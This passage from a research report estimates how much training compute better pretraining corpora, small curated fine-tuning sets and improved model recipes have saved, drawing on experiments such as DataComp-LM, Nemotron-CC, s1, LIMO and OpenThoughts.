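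Score gains can be roughly converted into compute, because Nvidia also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. It averaged 64.7, which is 6.9 points more than the full Nemotron-CC corpus gave at 1 trillion tokens, or about 6 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, DCLM-Baseline's lead over FineWeb-Edu is equivalent to about 4.3× as much compute, and the lead of Nemotron-CC's best part over DCLM-Baseline to about 3.3×. A developer with more compute would also enlarge the model, which would raise scores faster. If the average rose by 10 points per tenfold increase, the two multipliers would be 2.4× and 2.0×.

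How a model is built and trained can matter as much as its data. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) trained a standard model of the same size as Nvidia's on the best part of Nemotron-CC, with the same number of tokens and a carefully tuned learning rate. This model scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's, nearly as much as Nvidia gained by replacing DCLM-Baseline. Nvidia's ranking of the datasets still holds because all its runs used the same settings, but scores from different papers are not comparable. Each run of this size costs about $100,000, which helps explain why such comparisons are rare.

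### A spread of 3× and a jump of 10×

Gundlach and colleagues used the DataComp-LM experiments to estimate how much data had contributed to progress. They concluded that most older web corpora are within about 3× of one another in compute efficiency at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, while Li and colleagues claimed 10× for DCLM-Baseline. Gundlach and colleagues left data out of their main totals because they judged the evidence too uncertain.

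The DataComp-LM core scores give similar figures. Models trained on C4, Dolma, RedPajama and RefinedWeb scored between 34.2 and 36.9. At the earlier rate of 9.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, that spread is equivalent to about a 1.9× difference in compute. A model trained on DCLM-Baseline with the same compute scored 44.1, which is equivalent to using about 5.7× as much compute with RefinedWeb, the best of the four, or 11× as much with the worst. A claimed compute saving of 10× is therefore reasonable when the comparison is with a weak older corpus, but too high when it is with RefinedWeb.

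### The figures from DatologyAI

DatologyAI reports even larger savings for its own corpora, which it has a commercial interest in promoting. For its *Technical Deep-Dive* (2024), the company started with 540 billion tokens from RedPajama, with exact duplicates already removed, and reduced them to 180 billion by filtering, rephrasing and remixing. It then used the same recipe to train models with 2.7 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens from each of several corpora, and averaged each model's scores on 15 benchmarks.

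| Corpus | Average score | Saving from DatologyAI's corpus, with five worked examples | Saving with no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 52.0% | 7.7× | 9.1× |
| FineWeb-Edu | 54.4% | 4.6× | 3.4× |
| DCLM-Baseline | 56.1% | 3.4× | 2.8× |
| DatologyAI's corpus | 60.5% | – | – |

The scores are from tests that showed the model five worked examples first. Without examples, the saving over RedPajama was larger and the other two savings were smaller. DatologyAI trained its filters on reference text known to resemble its benchmark tasks, which probably helped its scores. The company says that it limited how often it repeated such text and that it checked for test questions.

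These results also give a second estimate of the gain from RedPajama to DCLM-Baseline. A model trained on DatologyAI's corpus matched the final score of the RedPajama model after about 23 billion tokens and that of the DCLM-Baseline model after about 53 billion. If the curves were parallel, DCLM-Baseline would save 53 / 23 ≈ 2.3× over RedPajama. The core scores from DataComp-LM imply a saving of at least 8× for the same pair.

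Both estimates are rough and use different benchmarks, but the main problem is probably that the curves are not parallel. DatologyAI trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens of RedPajama, and it still scored two points below the same model trained on 60 billion tokens of the company's corpus. Once a small model has almost stopped improving with more of the older text, the multiplier depends mostly on the score chosen for the comparison.

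DatologyAI trained models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of UberWeb. It reports that they perform as well as strong public models in many languages with 4 to 10 times less training compute. UberWeb's contribution is harder to judge because the comparison is with finished models from other developers, which differ in recipe as well as data.

Much of the apparent saving also comes from differences in model size. DatologyAI's 3-billion-parameter model beat the 1.2-billion-parameter LFM-2.5-1.2B with about a tenth of the training compute. But LFM-2.5-1.2B was heavily overtrained, on 28 trillion tokens, or more than 23,000 per parameter. If both models had trained on the same ordinary text, the refitted loss formula would predict a loss of 2.15 for DatologyAI's model and 2.18 for LFM-2.5-1.2B, so the larger model should have won even without better data. By the same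 formula, a 3-billion-parameter model would need more than 100 trillion tokens to match an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion, so DatologyAI's comparison of its 8-billion-parameter model with two 3-billion-parameter models has the same problem.

The company's smaller experiments are more informative because only the data changed. It trained 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in another language. The baseline text came from DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb2, a multilingual relative of FineWeb. Improving only the English half raised scores in the other languages by 3.9 percent on average, and improving both halves raised them by 16.9 percent. Ordinary filtering may still produce larger gains for non-English text, which has had less attention than English.

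### From single comparisons to a growth rate

Multiplying the gains from each corpus to the next gives one estimate of the rate of progress. The table uses the rough conversions above.

| Step | Years | Measure | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 to RefinedWeb | 2020–2023 | Core score | 1.5–1.9× |
| RefinedWeb to DCLM-Baseline | 2023–2024 | Core score | 5.7× |
| DCLM-Baseline to Nemotron-CC's best part | 2024 | Ten-task average | 2.0–3.3× |
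| DCLM-Baseline to FLUX | 2024–2026 | Overall benchmark score | 1.5× |

A chain that ends with Nemotron-CC gives a gain of 17× to 36× in four years, or 2.0× to 2.5× a year. A chain that ends with FLUX gives 13× to 17× in six years, or 1.5× to 1.6× a year. The second range is close to the 1.51× a year that Patel and Han measured directly, although they used other corpora and much smaller models. Progress was uneven, which the annual averages hide. The chain grew by only 1.1× to 1.2× a year until 2023, and then DCLM-Baseline brought a gain of 5.7× in about a year.

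This chain of comparisons is weak because its steps use different benchmarks and Nvidia's models used about eight times as much compute as the DataComp-LM models. Changing the scale can even reverse a ranking. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored higher than those trained on FineWeb on the common-sense test HellaSwag after 8 billion training tokens, but lower on it and two similar tests after 380 billion.

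Ultra-FineWeb is hard to place in the chain because Wang and colleagues compared it mainly with FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. In a separate experiment, a model trained on text they call DCLM-Pool averaged 45.6, compared with 45.9 for Ultra-FineWeb and 42.3 for FineWeb. DCLM-Pool normally refers to the unfiltered pool, which should score far below FineWeb, so they may have used DCLM-Baseline instead. If so, Ultra-FineWeb is only slightly better than a corpus released a year earlier.

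Measuring a reliable growth rate would require training the same set of models, in several sizes, on every corpus. *DataDecide* does something close to this, training even its largest models three times to separate real differences from chance, but those models have only 1 billion parameters.

### Why the Pile is an awkward point

The Pile came out a year after OpenWebText and is almost 40 times as large, yet Patel and Han found that training on it gave much worse results for the same compute. Progress measured from the Pile would therefore look much faster than progress measured from OpenWebText.

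One reason is that Patel and Han used ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The Pile's papers, patents and program code may not help much on these tests, but a test of programming or legal knowledge could favour the Pile.

The small scale of the experiment also favoured OpenWebText. At 20 tokens per parameter, Patel and Han's largest budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough for about 5.8 billion tokens, so a model could train on OpenWebText without repeating any of it. A 138-billion-token run, like those in DataComp-LM, would go through it about 15 times. Patel and Han expect the Pile to outperform OpenWebText in larger runs. They had to extrapolate to get the Pile's multiplier, so the exact figure is uncertain.

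### New text or better selection?

The Pile added new kinds of sources, but most of the later corpora in the table select from the same Common Crawl archive. C4 used one crawl, FineWeb used 96 and Nemotron-CC used 99. Using more crawls explains much of the growth from C4's 172 billion tokens to FineWeb's 15 trillion. This gave developers more text, but comparing corpora at a small, equal training budget doesn't measure that benefit.

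Quantity matters more in long training runs. Su and colleagues estimate that FineWeb-Edu has only 0.2 trillion tokens and DCLM-Baseline 1.0 trillion once near-copies are removed. Nemotron-CC has 4.4 trillion tokens of original text after the same kind of deduplication. Its 0.8-point lead over DCLM-Baseline therefore understates its value to a developer who would otherwise have to repeat text many times.

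Part of that increase came from finding good pages that earlier filters had missed. Su and colleagues compared the pages that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers selected from one crawl, and found that only 10 percent of the pages selected by either were selected by both. Keeping every page that any of three classifiers rated highly raised the share of text rated as high quality to 25 percent, compared with 9 to 14 percent for each classifier alone, without lowering benchmark scores. A different extraction program produced 29 percent more high-quality text, and exempting good pages from the usual cleaning rules raised MMLU scores by 2 points. Wang and colleagues instead kept only pages that several classifiers all selected, which raised their average score from 45.9 to 46.3 but left less text.

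Some work from 2026 reuses older corpora instead of collecting more text. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes FineWeb-Rescored, which repeats the FineWeb-Edu procedure on the same sample of pages, changing only the model that rates them. The developers made this change because they objected to restrictions that came with the original model. Such a release makes a corpus easier to use legally but does not necessarily save compute. *UltraX* (2026) presents a method for editing documents automatically and tests it on samples of existing corpora such as FineWeb, RedPajama-V2 and Ultra-FineWeb.

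The gains from better selection seem to be shrinking. DCLM-Baseline saved about 5.7× in training compute over RefinedWeb, but the 2026 filters that Reflection AI and the FLUX team measured against DCLM-Baseline saved only 1.35× and 1.5×. Ultra-FineWeb's lead over FineWeb-Edu was also smaller than FineWeb-Edu's lead over FineWeb. These are only a few comparisons, and a new method could still bring another large gain.

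Since DCLM-Baseline, corpora that include generated text, such as Nemotron-CC and BeyondWeb, have brought larger gains, although the reported gains don't count the compute used to generate the text. The main source of progress seems to have shifted from selecting web pages to rewriting them.

### What public corpora cannot show about private ones

The leading AI companies do not publish their training datasets, and Penedo and colleagues describe curation methods as closely guarded trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own web crawlers, so they do not depend on Common Crawl. The leading companies' datasets may be better than any public one, and the gap may be growing or shrinking.

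Release dates also don't reliably show when researchers discovered a method. Penedo and colleagues write that developers had already filtered the private corpora behind Llama 3 and Phi-3 with classifiers trained on a language model's ratings. FineWeb-Edu made the technique public and showed how well it worked. Some of the jump in 2024 may therefore have come from public researchers catching up with private ones. If so, the best private corpora improved earlier and perhaps more steadily.

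Private developers have also put more people and compute into improving data than open projects have. DatologyAI counted 69 authors on the data-related teams in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Idahl argues that most open projects spend the vast majority of their compute on training runs and little on improving data. Public corpora might have improved faster with larger budgets, so their rate of improvement is not an upper limit on what data research can achieve.

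The closest to a direct test is Nvidia's 15-trillion-token run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same number of tokens, so the two models used about the same compute. Su and colleagues tested both models. Nvidia's averaged 64.7 across ten tasks and Meta's averaged 64.2, while the gap on MMLU was larger, at 70.3 to 65.3. The result does not show which corpus is better, because more than half of Nvidia's training text came from outside Nemotron-CC and the training recipes differed. But it suggests that by the end of 2024, a developer relying heavily on public web text could match a model trained on Meta's private corpus.

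## Can a few hundred examples replace a large fine-tuning set?

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers fix this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. The training works as in pretraining, except that the loss is computed only on the answer.

A small fine-tuning set can greatly improve a strong model, but larger sets still produce better models. This partly supports reports from several teams that about a thousand well-chosen examples can match sets tens or hundreds of times as large. Fine-tuning sets are often large (the developers of Olmo 3 used more than 2 million examples), but fine-tuning takes so little compute that the size of the set hardly affects total training compute.

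### A thousand examples for a chatbot

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples totalling about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 of the examples from popular posts on sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

People compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They tended to prefer LIMA to Alpaca 65B, the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, and rated LIMA's answer as equal to or better than GPT-4's for 43 percent of prompts. In tests with a smaller model, filtering the examples for quality improved the answers by half a point on a six-point scale, but using up to 16 times as many examples from the same source did not improve them.

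These ratings depend heavily on tone and format, which a model might learn from a few examples. Mathematics is a stricter test because an answer is either right or wrong.

### How s1 and LIMO chose their examples

By 2025, developers were fine-tuning models on reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem at length and often checks itself before answering. Two teams tested whether a thousand traces or fewer would be enough. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters.

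For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected questions from 16 sources, mostly maths competitions and exams, and had Google's Gemini write a reasoning trace for each. They then filtered the pool for quality, difficulty and diversity.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Collect questions and traces | 59,029 |
| Quality: remove failed requests to Gemini | 54,116 |
| Quality: remove formatting errors, such as references to missing images | 51,581 |
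| Difficulty: remove questions that either of two Qwen2.5 models can solve | 24,496 |
| Diversity: sample across subjects | 1,000 |

For the last step, another model sorted the questions into subjects such as geometry and quantum theory. A program picked a subject at random and then a question within it, favouring longer traces so that each was twice as likely to be picked as the next longest. The researchers also added 384 questions from sources they trusted, including earlier problems from the competition they used as a test. They did not require correct answers, and only 53.6 percent of the final traces were right.

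In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) began with tens of millions of maths problems. They removed those that a 7-billion-parameter model could solve in a few attempts, then those that much stronger models solved too often. After balancing the topics, they had 817 problems. They gathered solutions from people and from several models, including DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, and kept only solutions with correct answers. From these they chose solutions that were well organised, explained the difficult steps and included frequent checks of the results.

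### The scores

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests. AIME is an American school competition with 30 problems a year, MATH500 has 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions at PhD level. Most figures come from Muennighoff and colleagues, and LIMO's come from Ye and colleagues.

| Model | Fine-tuning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
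|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, made to think longer | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | Not published | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

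To make s1 reason for longer, the researchers added the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped. This uses more compute for each answer and is separate from the training examples, so the second row more fairly measures what the examples achieved. Both small sets produced models that beat o1-preview at maths but not at science. The set of 800,000 examples still gave a much higher AIME score.

Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned the same base model on two larger sets. Fine-tuning on a sample of 100,000 problems with short solutions made the model worse. Fine-tuning on OpenThoughts-114k, a set of 114,000 reasoning traces, produced a model that averaged 70.4 on AIME 2024, MATH500 and another competition, compared with 81.3 for LIMO.

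The second comparison may be unfair to the larger set. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, report an average of 83.7 on the same three tests for their 32-billion-parameter model trained on those 114,000 examples. The two teams scored answers with different software, but the 13-point gap between their results suggests that Ye and colleagues could have trained a better model on the larger set.

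### Does careful selection matter?

Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same model on other subsets of their pool to see how much the selection helped. They let every model think for up to about 30,000 tokens, so the scores for s1 differ slightly from those above.

| Fine-tuning set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
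| s1's 1,000 examples | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 examples | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Training on the 1,000 longest traces gave the best GPQA score, 59.6, but did worse than s1's selection of 1,000 on the two maths tests. Training on the full pool worked about as well as training on s1's 1,000.

However, the AIME scores are very noisy. The test has 30 problems worth 3.3 points each, so the selected examples beat the random ones by four problems. The standard error for a model that solves half the problems is about 9 points. The researchers' 95 percent interval for the difference between the full pool and s1's selection runs from −13 to +20 points, so the full pool could be much better or somewhat worse. On MATH500, where chance matters less, selection gained only 2.4 points over random choice.

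Scores also change between runs of the same model. Muennighoff and colleagues saw outputs that matched for thousands of tokens, then differed in one token and ended with different answers. Guha and colleagues ran s1 repeatedly, with more randomness in its answers, and it averaged 35.0 on AIME 2024. Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts at each AIME problem, so LIMO's 57.1 is more reliable than a score from a single attempt at each problem.

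### Larger sets still produce better models

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to find the best way to build a reasoning dataset, then used that method to make 1.2 million examples. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on different amounts of this data.

| Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 70.8 | 24.6 |
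| 12,000 | 34.0 | 84.0 | 45.6 |
| 100,000 | 54.3 | 89.0 | 51.0 |
| 1.2 million | 69.0 | 90.0 | 53.7 |

Increasing the set from 12,000 to 1.2 million examples doubled the AIME score but added only 6 points on MATH500. A small set can therefore look sufficient on an easy test but fall far short on a harder one.

The quality of the examples also matters a great deal. The same model scored 29.3 on AIME 2024 after training on the older OpenThoughts-114k, less than it did with 12,000 of the newer examples. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) describes a method for generating hard and varied examples directly, and 5,000 of them matched the 89,000 maths examples in an OpenThoughts set. But the newer OpenThoughts examples are much better than the older ones, so matching an older set does not show that 5,000 examples are enough to reach the best possible score.

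*NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues at Meta, 2025) tested the "less is more" claim by fine-tuning a Llama and a Qwen model on sets of 1,000 to 500,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Both models kept improving as the sets grew, even when the researchers picked the examples at random. The models improved more per example when the questions were hard and called for varied reasoning strategies.

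More data does not always help, though. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), doubling a set of mixed quality barely changed the average score and lowered maths accuracy by 4.92 percent. Adding 0.4 percent more examples, all of high quality, helped more. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that training for reasoning depends less on the number of examples than other training does, and that fewer than 1,000 often suffice.

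The experiments also contradict some of the rules used for s1 and LIMO. Guha and colleagues did confirm that hard questions and those that get long answers work best, with a gain of about 4 to 6 points over random questions. But taking programming questions from the two best sources gave a higher average score (41.3) than taking them from 16 sources (36.4), and removing wrong answers did not help.

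### Small and large sets at equal compute

In the OpenThoughts experiments, the model trained on 1.2 million examples also used about 12 times as much fine-tuning compute as the one trained on 100,000. A developer with a fixed budget can instead train on a small set many times. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained each model for 51,200 updates, with one example per update, and varied only the number of distinct examples. The table gives the average score on GPQA and two years of AIME.

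| Different examples | Epochs | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 12,800 | 4 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Training Olmo3-7B on 400 examples repeated 128 times worked more than twice as well as training it on 51,200 examples used once. The researchers chose the examples at random, so this gain came from repetition, not careful selection. The two Qwen models also did better with repetition, but only up to a point.

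Much of the improvement came from models learning to finish their answers. Models trained for one epoch reached the end of their answer 24 percent of the time, compared with about 89 percent for models trained for 32 epochs. A model that runs out of space before answering gets no credit. The result therefore shows that one epoch is too little training to learn the format of a long answer, but it is weaker evidence of how much maths the models learned.

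*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports similar results for a 14-billion-parameter model. Training on 2,500 examples eight times clearly beat training on 20,000 once, for the same number of steps. But the benefit depends on the kind of reasoning trace. In *Zipping the Thought* (2026), repeating 6,000 examples with shortened reasoning 64 times helped with one shortening method but hurt with another.

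These results are compatible with the gains from larger sets, because repetition stops helping once the model has memorised its examples. Kopiczko and colleagues trained on maths traces from an 8-billion-parameter teacher (the model that writes the examples). With a budget of 6,400 updates, 400 examples gave the best accuracy. With four times that budget, 1,600 examples were best, and accuracy rose from 26.1 to 35.5. The best number of epochs was 16 in both cases. Guha and colleagues trained on each of their 1.2 million examples five times, for a total of 6 million passes. If 16 epochs were still best at that scale, the ideal set for the same amount of training would have about 375,000 examples. That is a very long extrapolation, but it suggests that a developer with a larger budget needs far more than a thousand examples.

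The score after fine-tuning may also be the wrong target, because many developers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that repeating a small set raises the fine-tuning score, while more varied data gives a lower score at first. It warns that a high score at this stage does not always lead to good results after reinforcement learning.

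### Do the examples draw out abilities the model already has?

Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style to use. Muennighoff and colleagues make a similar argument about reasoning. In this elicitation explanation, a thousand reasoning traces may only activate an ability the model already learned from the many worked solutions in its pretraining text. Ye and colleagues add that the number of examples needed depends on how much the model already knows and how well the examples show it how to use that knowledge.

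Some of the evidence supports this. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training set raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45.2 to 76.1 percent, which is hard to explain if the model had to learn conversation from scratch. Kopiczko and colleagues trained one model on traces with correct answers and another on traces with wrong answers. After 16 epochs, the second scored slightly higher on AIME 2024 and GPQA. If the examples mainly taught mathematics, the errors should have lowered the second model's scores. But traces with wrong answers still contain many correct steps, and they may come from harder problems.

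The form of the traces matters much more. When Guha and colleagues removed the passages in which the teacher reconsidered its work, the average trace shrank from about 11,600 tokens to 330, and the average score fell from 51.4 to 26.3. Longer solutions also gave slightly better results in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), which used 50 problems with one solution each.

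**Weaker base models.** If fine-tuning draws out existing abilities, a small set should do less for a model with weaker pretraining. Ye and colleagues also trained Qwen1.5-32B, which is older than LIMO's base model but the same size, on LIMO's examples. It scored 10.0 on AIME 2024 and 60.4 on MATH500, compared with 57.1 and 94.8 for the newer model. They do not report the older model's scores before this training, so its improvement is unknown. Very small models can get worse. *Through the Valley* (2025) reports that training them on 8,000 to 16,000 long traces often led to long answers full of mistakes.

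A larger fine-tuning set can partly make up for a weaker base model. With 100,000 OpenThoughts examples, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 43.2 to 83.8 on MATH500, while a Qwen model rose from 70.6 to 89.0. The elicitation explanation can account for this only if weaker models need many more examples to bring out the same ability. A simpler reading is that large sets also teach new things. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) supports this reading. It identified 138 methods for solving maths problems and found that larger training sets covered more of the rare ones, and that models trained on those sets used the rare methods more often.

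The pretraining text for the base model, Qwen2.5, may have included some of the test questions. The MATH problems date from 2021, and AIME 2024 took place before Alibaba released Qwen2.5. Muennighoff and colleagues removed examples that overlapped with the tests from their own fine-tuning set, but they could not remove test questions from Alibaba's pretraining text.

AIME 2025 is a cleaner test because it took place after s1 came out. Without the added thinking time, s1 fell from 50.0 on the 2024 problems to 26.7 on the new ones. LIMO fell from 56.3 to 44.6. DeepSeek-R1, which learned from far more data, also fell, from 79.8 to 70.0, so the new problems may be harder, but s1's drop was much larger than the other two. LIMO's gains did carry over to some unfamiliar material. It scored 75.4 on a 2024 Chinese maths competition, compared with 27.3 for the base model, although its training examples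 contained no Chinese problems.

**Stronger teachers.** Much of s1's weakness on new problems came from its teacher, Gemini. A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues kept the same 1,000 questions but replaced Gemini's traces with DeepSeek-R1's. The new model scored 50.0 on AIME 2025, up from 26.7. Guha and colleagues also tried traces from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 on the same questions. The resulting model scored 40.0 on AIME 2024, while the models trained on Gemini's and DeepSeek-R1's traces both scored 56.7. The choice of teacher can matter at least as much as the choice of questions.

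A weaker model can be a better teacher. QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, scored lower on average than DeepSeek-R1, but students trained on its maths traces averaged 71.6, compared with 64.8 for those trained on DeepSeek-R1's. With either teacher, the thousand traces depend on a great deal of earlier training, and as with other synthetic data, it is unclear whether to count that compute when estimating the savings.

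Elicitation therefore seems to explain the first large jump in score, when a strong model learns to work at length and check itself, but not why scores keep rising as the training set grows to hundreds of thousands of examples.

### What a small set saves

Fine-tuning takes so little compute that even a huge reduction in examples barely changes the total. The s1 set has 4.7 million tokens, and the researchers trained on it for five epochs. With 32 billion parameters, that takes

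6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4.7 × 10⁶) × 5 ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The next table compares this with larger sets and with pretraining a model of the same size on 15 trillion tokens, a typical amount for recent models. The estimates for the larger sets use their average trace lengths, about 3,600 tokens for the s1 pool and 11,600 for OpenThoughts, and assume five epochs.

| Training | Tokens per epoch | Compute (FLOP) | Share of pretraining compute |
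|---|---|---|---|
| s1's 1,000 examples | 4.7 million | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | 0.00016% |
| Full s1 pool, 59,000 examples | 212 million | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 0.007% |
| OpenThoughts, 1.2 million examples | 13.9 billion | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.5% |
| Pretraining | 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 100% |

Using s1's thousand examples instead of the full pool reduces the number of examples by a factor of 59. Even if they are as good as the full pool, the compute multiplier for the whole model is only about 1.00007. Replacing 1.2 million examples with a thousand would still give a multiplier of only about 1.005, and the resulting model would be worse.

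The savings matter much more to someone who starts with a finished model. Fine-tuning s1 took 7 chip-hours, compared with 394 for the full pool. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost of those 7 chip-hours at a few tens of dollars. On the 16 chips the s1 team used, a run took 26 minutes, while the full pool would take about a day. A team can therefore try dozens of small sets in the time needed to test one large one, and university groups can do such research without a big budget.

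A small set also needs less expert work. Zhou and colleagues say that writing varied prompts and careful answers by hand is laborious and hard to scale. Ye and colleagues read and discussed 817 solutions, which a team could not do with 1.2 million.

A strong teacher model can sometimes replace most of the expert work. Guha and colleagues trained a model to classify US Supreme Court opinions as liberal, conservative or neither, using 2,000 opinions with several traces each from the teacher, DeepSeek-R1. The trained model's accuracy was 82.8 percent when they used experts' labels to remove wrong traces, and 81.9 percent when they used no expert labels and kept the traces that agreed with the teacher's most common answer. The teacher scored 73.9 percent.

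Finding a small set can take more compute than training on it. Muennighoff and colleagues generated all 59,000 traces before discarding most, and ran two models on the questions to test their difficulty. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems. If a 7-billion-parameter model attempted each of 10 million problems once, using 1,000 tokens per attempt, that alone would take about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 30 times the compute used to fine-tune s1. Both teams released their sets, so other developers can use them without repeating the search.

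## Has better data saved more compute than better model design?

Since 2019, better public datasets have probably saved more pretraining compute than better public model recipes, at least for small models and easy benchmarks. In the one experiment that varied both, new data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and new recipes by a factor of 3.7. Over a longer period, the largest saving seems to come from a single change in model design, the 2017 Transformer. Both findings come from models far smaller than those AI companies sell.

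### Crossing recipes with corpora

Patel and Han chose one public model recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the corpora from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb. They trained models on combinations of recipe and corpus at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, trying several model sizes at each budget to find the best split of compute between parameters and tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest budget is enough for a model with about 290 million parameters. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks with mostly multiple-choice questions.

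The table gives the compute multipliers at 10¹⁹ FLOP, relative to the 2019 versions. The last figure in the bottom row follows from the yearly rate.

| What changed | Gain per year | One standard deviation either way | Gain from 2019 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus only | 1.51× | 1.45–1.57× | 12.0× |
| Recipe only | 1.24× | 1.19–1.29× | 3.7× |
| Both | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× | about 15× |

The ranges cover the variation between repeated runs, but Patel and Han expect the true uncertainty about recipes to be larger because they did little tuning. They mainly tuned the peak learning rate, searching for the best value at five combinations of model size and training length and using a fitted formula to set it everywhere else. For OLMo 2, they used the settings its developers had published for small models. If the formula worked poorly for the older recipes, the comparison would exaggerate progress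 in model design.

Some results look odd. The GPT-NeoX recipe did better than GPT-2's at the four smaller budgets but worse at 10¹⁹ FLOP. It still had a lower loss there on text from FineWeb-Edu, so the reversal may be noise in the benchmark scores. Training with the GPT-3 recipe was unstable on the Pile, and models trained on the Pile did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText. Choosing a different recipe or corpus to represent a year could therefore change the totals noticeably.

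The design also leaves out several kinds of progress. Every model used GPT-2's tokenizer and read at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so the results don't include gains from better tokenizers or better handling of long documents. They exclude changes that make chips run faster without reducing the number of operations. Most of the corpora are selections from Common Crawl, so the 12.0× figure hardly reflects synthetic text or text written by paid experts.

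### Why the two savings do not multiply

If the two savings were independent, changing both the corpus and the recipe would save 12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44×, but Patel and Han measured about 15×. Noise probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because multiplying the low ends of the two ranges in the table still gives about 26×, which is above the high end of about 20× for the joint change.

Patel and Han nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and fitted a simple formula to the scores:

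score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the corpus.

The separate effects of recipe and corpus, added together, explain 88 percent of the variation. The other 12 percent combines noise with any interaction between recipe and corpus, which can't be distinguished because each combination was run only once.

That result concerns benchmark points, which can add up even when compute savings do not multiply. Suppose that scores rise by 5 points per tenfold increase in compute when only the corpus or only the recipe is new. A 12.0× saving then adds 5.4 points and a 3.7× saving adds 2.8, so changing both adds 8.2 points. If scores for the new recipe on the new corpus rise by 7 points per tenfold increase, 8.2 points equal a 15× saving. Multiplying the two savings would give 44×, an overestimate by a factor of three. The claim of independence therefore holds at most for scores at one budget.

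The shortfall also makes it harder to divide the total saving between data and recipes. Suppose that Patel and Han measured each saving with the other factor in its 2019 version. Then a developer who already has the 2025 corpus saves only 15 / 12.0 ≈ 1.25× by adopting the 2025 recipe, while one who already has the recipe saves 15 / 3.7 ≈ 4× by adopting the corpus. A Shapley decomposition, which averages a factor's contribution over both orders of adoption, gives data about 7× and recipes about 2.2×, so data still saves more. A proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund would apply this method to a similar experiment with old and new data, but it has no results yet.

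Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall within model design. They reversed four changes that developers had made to the Transformer since 2017. The savings measured one at a time multiply to 3.55×, but reversing all four together showed a saving of only 1.33×. They suggest the analogy of a Model T engine, which would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Replacing one part of a system whose parts suit each other makes that part look more important than it was.

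### The Transformer's share

Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became about 22,000 times as compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this gain by testing individual changes on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters.

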